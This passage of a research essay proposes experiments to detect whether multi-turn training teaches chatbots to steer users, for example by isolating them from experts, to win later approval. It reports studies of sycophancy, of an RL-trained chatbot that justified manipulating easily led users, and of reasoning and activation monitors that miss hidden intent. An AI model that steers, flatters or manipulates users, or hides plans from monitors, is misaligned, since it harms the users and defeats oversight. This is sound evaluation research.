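The main confound is that a reply can also raise later approval by getting information for the assistant, as a clarifying question does. To separate this from steering, the experimenter could have the same later replies rated by two versions of the user, one with the beliefs and wishes he started with and one as he is after the conversation. Better-informed replies should get higher ratings from both, whereas steering should raise ratings mainly from the changed user. Abdulhai and colleagues' method of recording the listener's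 beliefs after each message would show when the change happened. The experimenter would need to record the direction and size of each change as well as the belief's distance from the truth, because a model can also steer someone towards a true belief.

The later-rating copy might learn to exploit a quirk of the simulated user. Suh and colleagues note that language models playing users tend to respond predictably, which makes it easier to learn a sequence of moves that works on them. The experimenter should therefore repeat the measurement with a different simulated user that was not used to train either copy.

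A difference between the copies could also mean that one had learned less. In small pilot runs, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. The best version never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. An agent that does little will also avoid misbehaving. The experimenter should therefore make sure both copies are about equally good at ordinary tasks before comparing them for steering, and should train several pairs from different random starts.

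This experiment would show what a kind of training can teach, but it wouldn't directly explain a released model's behavior. A developer with access to that model could train it further, crediting each reply only with its own rating. Replies that give up approval now for approval later should then become less common, while flattery should remain. As a control, the developer would give a second copy the same amount of training with later ratings included. In the grid task, Farquhar and colleagues similarly started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to stop.

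### Pairing users who differ only later

The paired-user test checks whether a model makes a costly move only with the users who will repay it. Williams and colleagues' experiment with favourite colours provides most of the design, but their two groups gave different ratings immediately. For this test, both groups must react to the first reply in the same way. The numbers from the pi example would work:

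| First reply | User | Rating now | Rating of next reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Likes red or blue | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Steering | Likes red | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Steering | Likes blue | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A policy that has learned only from immediate ratings should validate everyone. If training has rewarded first replies for later ratings, the policy should steer users who like red and validate those who like blue. The test measures how much more often users who like red receive the steering reply than users who like blue, and compares that difference with the one before training.

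No more than half of the users should like red. If most did, steering everyone would earn more on average than validating everyone, and a model could learn to steer without using the colour. Training another copy with the colours reversed would rule out the possibility that the model simply associated red with risky ideas.

Applying the test to a released model is harder, because the experimenter has to guess which clues predicted later reward in its training. The experimenter could compare a user who mentions opening the app every day with one who says he uses it once a year. A model trained on return visits might make more effort to keep the daily user, or to win over the yearly one. If it treated them alike, the experimenter might have chosen the wrong clue.

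The main confound is that agreement can win approval both now and later. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies increased people's trust in the AI model, and warns that this may lead them to use such models more. Many of the people who return every day may therefore be people who enjoy flattery immediately, and a model that flatters them more could be responding to what they like now. To run the test with real users, the experimenter would first have to ask both groups to rate single replies and keep only the replies that the two groups rate equally.

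### Telling the model that the conversation is ending

The last-turn test needs no access to training, so an outside evaluator can run it on a released chatbot. The evaluator takes a conversation history in which the model often gives up immediate approval, such as by discouraging the user from consulting experts when he would rather have plain praise. The evaluator then adds a notice to the final message that the conversation will either end after the next reply or continue for ten more turns. Keeping the rest of the message the same, the evaluator generates many replies with each notice and measures how often the model still gives up immediate approval in this way.

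The compounding account predicts no difference between the two notices, because the history and the user's immediate wishes are the same. A model that anticipates the later effect and makes the move because of it should stop when no later turns remain. If the move continues after both notices, the result is less informative, because the model may have learned the move as a habit from later reward, or the move may earn immediate approval in a way the evaluator has missed.

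A drop alone could have another cause, because people want different things from a final reply. A user who is leaving may want a summary or a kind farewell, and a model that optimizes only for the next rating would change its reply to match. The evaluator can check this by adding a third notice, which says the user is finished with the topic for today but will return tomorrow. This situation calls for the same sort of farewell, but the model can still earn reward later. If the model stops giving up immediate approval after this notice too, it is probably responding to the farewell.

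With access to training, an experimenter can test a more exact prediction by varying the length of the training conversations and telling the model the length at the start. In the earlier example, a move lowers reward by 0.2 now and raises it by 0.05 on each later reply. If training has taught the model to take later reward into account, it should make the move when at least five more replies will follow and avoid it when fewer than four will. Politeness would be a poor explanation for a change at that point, especially if the point shifted when the experimenter retrained the model with a different initial loss.

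The announced endings must come at different positions in the conversation. If every training conversation had two replies, as in action-advice, the model could learn that the second reply is always the last and ignore the announcement. It might then steer in its first reply and flatter in its second, regardless of what the user had said about leaving.

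## Looking for a plan in the model's reasoning and activations

In the last-turn test, an evaluator infers a plan from a change in behaviour. An evaluator can also look for the plan itself in the reasoning that some models write before replying, or in their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. Both methods need a definition of planned steering that applies to a single reply.

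### Intending an effect on the user

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent if it were certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would have no reason to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He knew it would, but he didn't intend it, because he would still light the fire if something else were sure to destroy the car.

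In the example about the digits of pi, the steering reply (S), which warns the user that experts dismiss outsiders, beats validation (V) 1.5 to 1.3 only because it wins his trust, which raises the next score to 0.9. If he has already decided to work only with the assistant, the next reply will earn 0.9 either way, so V totals 1.7 and S still totals 1.5. A model that chose S to win his trust should then switch to V, while a model that writes S out of habit would keep writing S.

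Training can reward an outcome without producing an intention to cause it. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still headed for the far end. By this definition, the agent never intended to get the coin, even though that was the goal of the game. Multi-turn training could similarly teach a chatbot to isolate users without the chatbot representing what isolation achieves.

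Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. It recommended the aspirin once he added that an ambulance was on its way. The researchers count this change as evidence that GPT-4's first answer was intended to get him medical help.

Another example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It is more likely that the extra sentence helped the model identify what the instructions were for, or led it to give safety more weight relative to helpfulness.

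A user who says he now trusts only the chatbot could cause the same problem, because safety training may have taught the model to respond cautiously to isolated users. The evaluator should therefore check what replaces S. A model that was steering according to a plan should switch to the plain praise of V, whereas a cautious model would probably advise the user to show the idea to a mathematician. If S continues, the model may still have a second purpose, such as keeping the user away from criticism, and the evaluator would have to guarantee both outcomes at once.

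Ward and colleagues prove that such behaviour reveals intention in an agent that always makes the best choice and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They are unsure how closely language models fit that description, which is one reason to look inside the model as well.

### A chatbot's private reasoning

Williams and colleagues examined the written reasoning of a chatbot trained in a version of their therapy environment where 10% of users rewarded harmful advice. They gave it a hidden scratchpad to use before replying, which it hadn't had during training. They then showed it the same user twice, once with traits that marked him as easily led and once as independent.

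The easily led version's reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even when the researchers had written the opening to make this as hard as possible. It quite often accepted manipulating or deceiving him, supposedly for his own good. It rarely gave openly harmful motives without appealing to his welfare. Having room to reason almost never led the model to drop the harmful advice.

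Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). In psychology, motivated reasoning means constructing elaborate arguments for a conclusion one already favours. Here, training had made certain advice more likely, and the model justified that advice on the scratchpad, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. The researchers speculate that the model had somehow internalised the excuses it gave users and reused them in its private reasoning.

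The traces would be evidence of intent in Ward and colleagues' sense if they accurately showed how the model reached its answers. Williams and colleagues don't conclude that the model had such intent, because earlier research had found that written reasoning can misrepresent this process. They also discuss examples but don't report how often each motive appeared.

Another reason for caution is that a model's reasoning can mention later effects even when training never rewarded them. These training conversations were only one reply long, so the reward did not depend on later effects, yet the model still appealed to the user's ultimate benefit.

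### How much written reasoning leaves out

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. They also warned that this misses some misbehaviour and that developers' choices could make the method less useful.

Recent evidence suggests that newer models write down less of what they compute. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that researchers still poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

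Activations can also contain information that the model never writes down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model treated a situation as a test without saying so. The researchers corroborated the finding with other methods.

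Finding no plan to influence the user in a model's reasoning is only weak evidence against planned steering. A model doesn't need long reasoning to decide to warn a user about experts, so it could choose the warning for its effect without writing that down. GPT-4o doesn't write out separate reasoning before it replies.

If the reasoning contains a plan, the evaluator can test whether the plan affects the replies. Suppose a model writes that the user will rely on it more if he distrusts experts. The evaluator deletes that sentence, or replaces it with a prediction that he will leave, and has the model continue from the edited reasoning. If the replies stay the same across many attempts, the sentence was probably not the reason for them.

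### Planning within a reply

Researchers have found plans in activations, but the clearest example spans only one line of verse. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it wrote the next line, which ended in "rabbit". They broke the model's activity down into features, components that often correspond to a recognisable concept or word.

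Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to write the line without planning the rhyme in advance. Suppressing these features and strengthening one for "green" changed which final word was likely, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, and their method produces a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

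*What's the plan?* (2026) used simpler techniques on a wider range of models and also found that altering activations could change the rhyme. But it notes that rhyming takes little planning ability, since earlier poetry generators did it with relatively simple tools.

A later word can also be predictable from activations without any plan. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this kind of predictability. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the current one. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps with the current token, and some of this happens to be useful later.

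To separate them, Wu and colleagues trained one model normally and another "myopically", so that errors at later tokens could not shape what the model computed at earlier ones. Farquhar and colleagues later blocked credit between steps in a similar way. On an artificial task that required preparation, Wu's normal model did far better than the myopic one, with an error of 0.003 compared with 1.03 in one version.

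On ordinary English the difference was small. A model with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a prediction error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading the earlier text. Wu and colleagues also estimated that preparing for later tokens raised the normal model's error at the current token by only 0.02.

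They found more pre-caching in larger models, but the largest they tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes a simple predictor trained to guess tokens up to five places ahead from the activations of Gemma 2, an open Google model. Features that were directly useful for predicting the next token contributed more to these guesses than pre-cached features did, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation.

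How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mainly encoded the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths encoded a good deal about later ones. The rhyme result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' small average effect because a particular later word matters more in a rhyme than in most prose.

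### From one reply to the next turn

Planning a rhyme is different from planning a change in a user. The rhyme is part of the reply the model is writing, and a rater judges the finished reply, so single-turn training rewards planning within a reply. A model that fits the compounding account perfectly might therefore still choose a rhyme before writing the words that lead up to it. A plan across turns has to rely on influencing the user, because the model doesn't write the user's next message.

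Models can make such plans when someone instructs them to. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana" and told it that he would do so only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, then hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. After the user said "monkey", it moved on to "banana". This shows that GPT-4 could pursue a goal over two turns, but it doesn't show that training gives chatbots such goals without an instruction.

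The design of language models allows a plan to last across replies. The activations at each token depend only on the text up to that point, so a model that processes an unchanged history again computes the same activations for its earlier replies. A plan represented in the activations for the third reply could still influence the tenth, as long as the earlier text remains in the context window.

### Reading and changing a forecast of the user

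A direct test would look in the model's activations for a forecast of the user's later state and check whether the model uses that forecast to choose a reply. The best model to test would be one that, in behavioural tests, had already given up immediate approval for later gain.

1. The evaluator runs many conversations in which the model could write either V or S, and records how much the simulated user trusts the assistant several turns later.
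2. The evaluator trains a probe, a simple program that predicts this later trust from the model's activations at the end of the user's message and during the reply.
3. The evaluator tests the probe on new users, and compares it with a similar program that sees only the text.
4. While the model writes new replies, the evaluator holds the signal that the probe found at a fixed value and counts how often the model still chooses S.

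The probe might succeed just by detecting the user's current traits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. A user who is gullible now is likely to be trusting later too. The evaluator should therefore include pairs of users who react alike now and differ only later. The forecast should also change with the reply, because a plan requires the model to represent what difference S would make.

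Even a good forecast would not establish planned steering. A language model is trained to predict text that includes many conversations, and anticipating how people respond helps it do that. It might therefore represent the user's future trust without using that information to choose its reply, which is why the fourth step is necessary.

In the pi example, fixing the forecast makes the next reply appear to earn the same amount whichever reply comes first:

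| Forecast of the user's later trust | Total for V | Total for S |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at high | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at low | 1.3 | 1.1 |

A model that chooses S for its later effect should switch to V at both settings, because S is 0.2 worse than V now and no longer appears to make any difference later. If the signal is only a cue, such as an impression that the user is gullible, that triggers a habit, strengthening and weakening it should push the model in opposite directions. This contrast is more informative than a change in the reply alone, since almost any large enough change to the activations will alter the reply.

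The evaluator should also make random alterations of the same size, to check that S doesn't disappear just because the intervention disrupted the model. A second check is to test the method on a model instructed to win the user's trust over several turns. If the method can't find a plan there, its failure to find one elsewhere is little evidence that there isn't one. Even a sound method could miss a plan if applied in the wrong place, as would have happened in the rhyme experiment at any token except the line break.

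### The state of the tools

Many of the tools for this test already exist. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their system for popular open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe another tool, the J++ lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. They have published the code but ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

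The nearest precedent for the probe is *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, along with probes that detect it in real time. A forecast of how a user will change may be harder to isolate than reward hacking, which is something the model is doing at that moment.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes plans at the research organisation Transluce for an AI system that could answer questions about other models. These questions include whether a model treats a user differently after inferring something about the user's identity, and whether its written reasoning contributes to its answer or justifies one it had already reached. Answers to both would help in testing for planned steering, but providing them is a goal for a future system.

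Lindsey's December 2026 update describes a similar move at Anthropic towards practical tools. The company's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how models work, which has proved difficult. It now gives more weight to research that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has proved easier, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such methods, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

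Training rewards activation descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction of the activations, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. A description that mentioned a user's growing dependence would therefore be a reason to run the intervention, not a substitute for it. Outsiders can already attempt the full test on open models, but for ChatGPT or Claude, the developer would have to run it or give an evaluator access to the activations.
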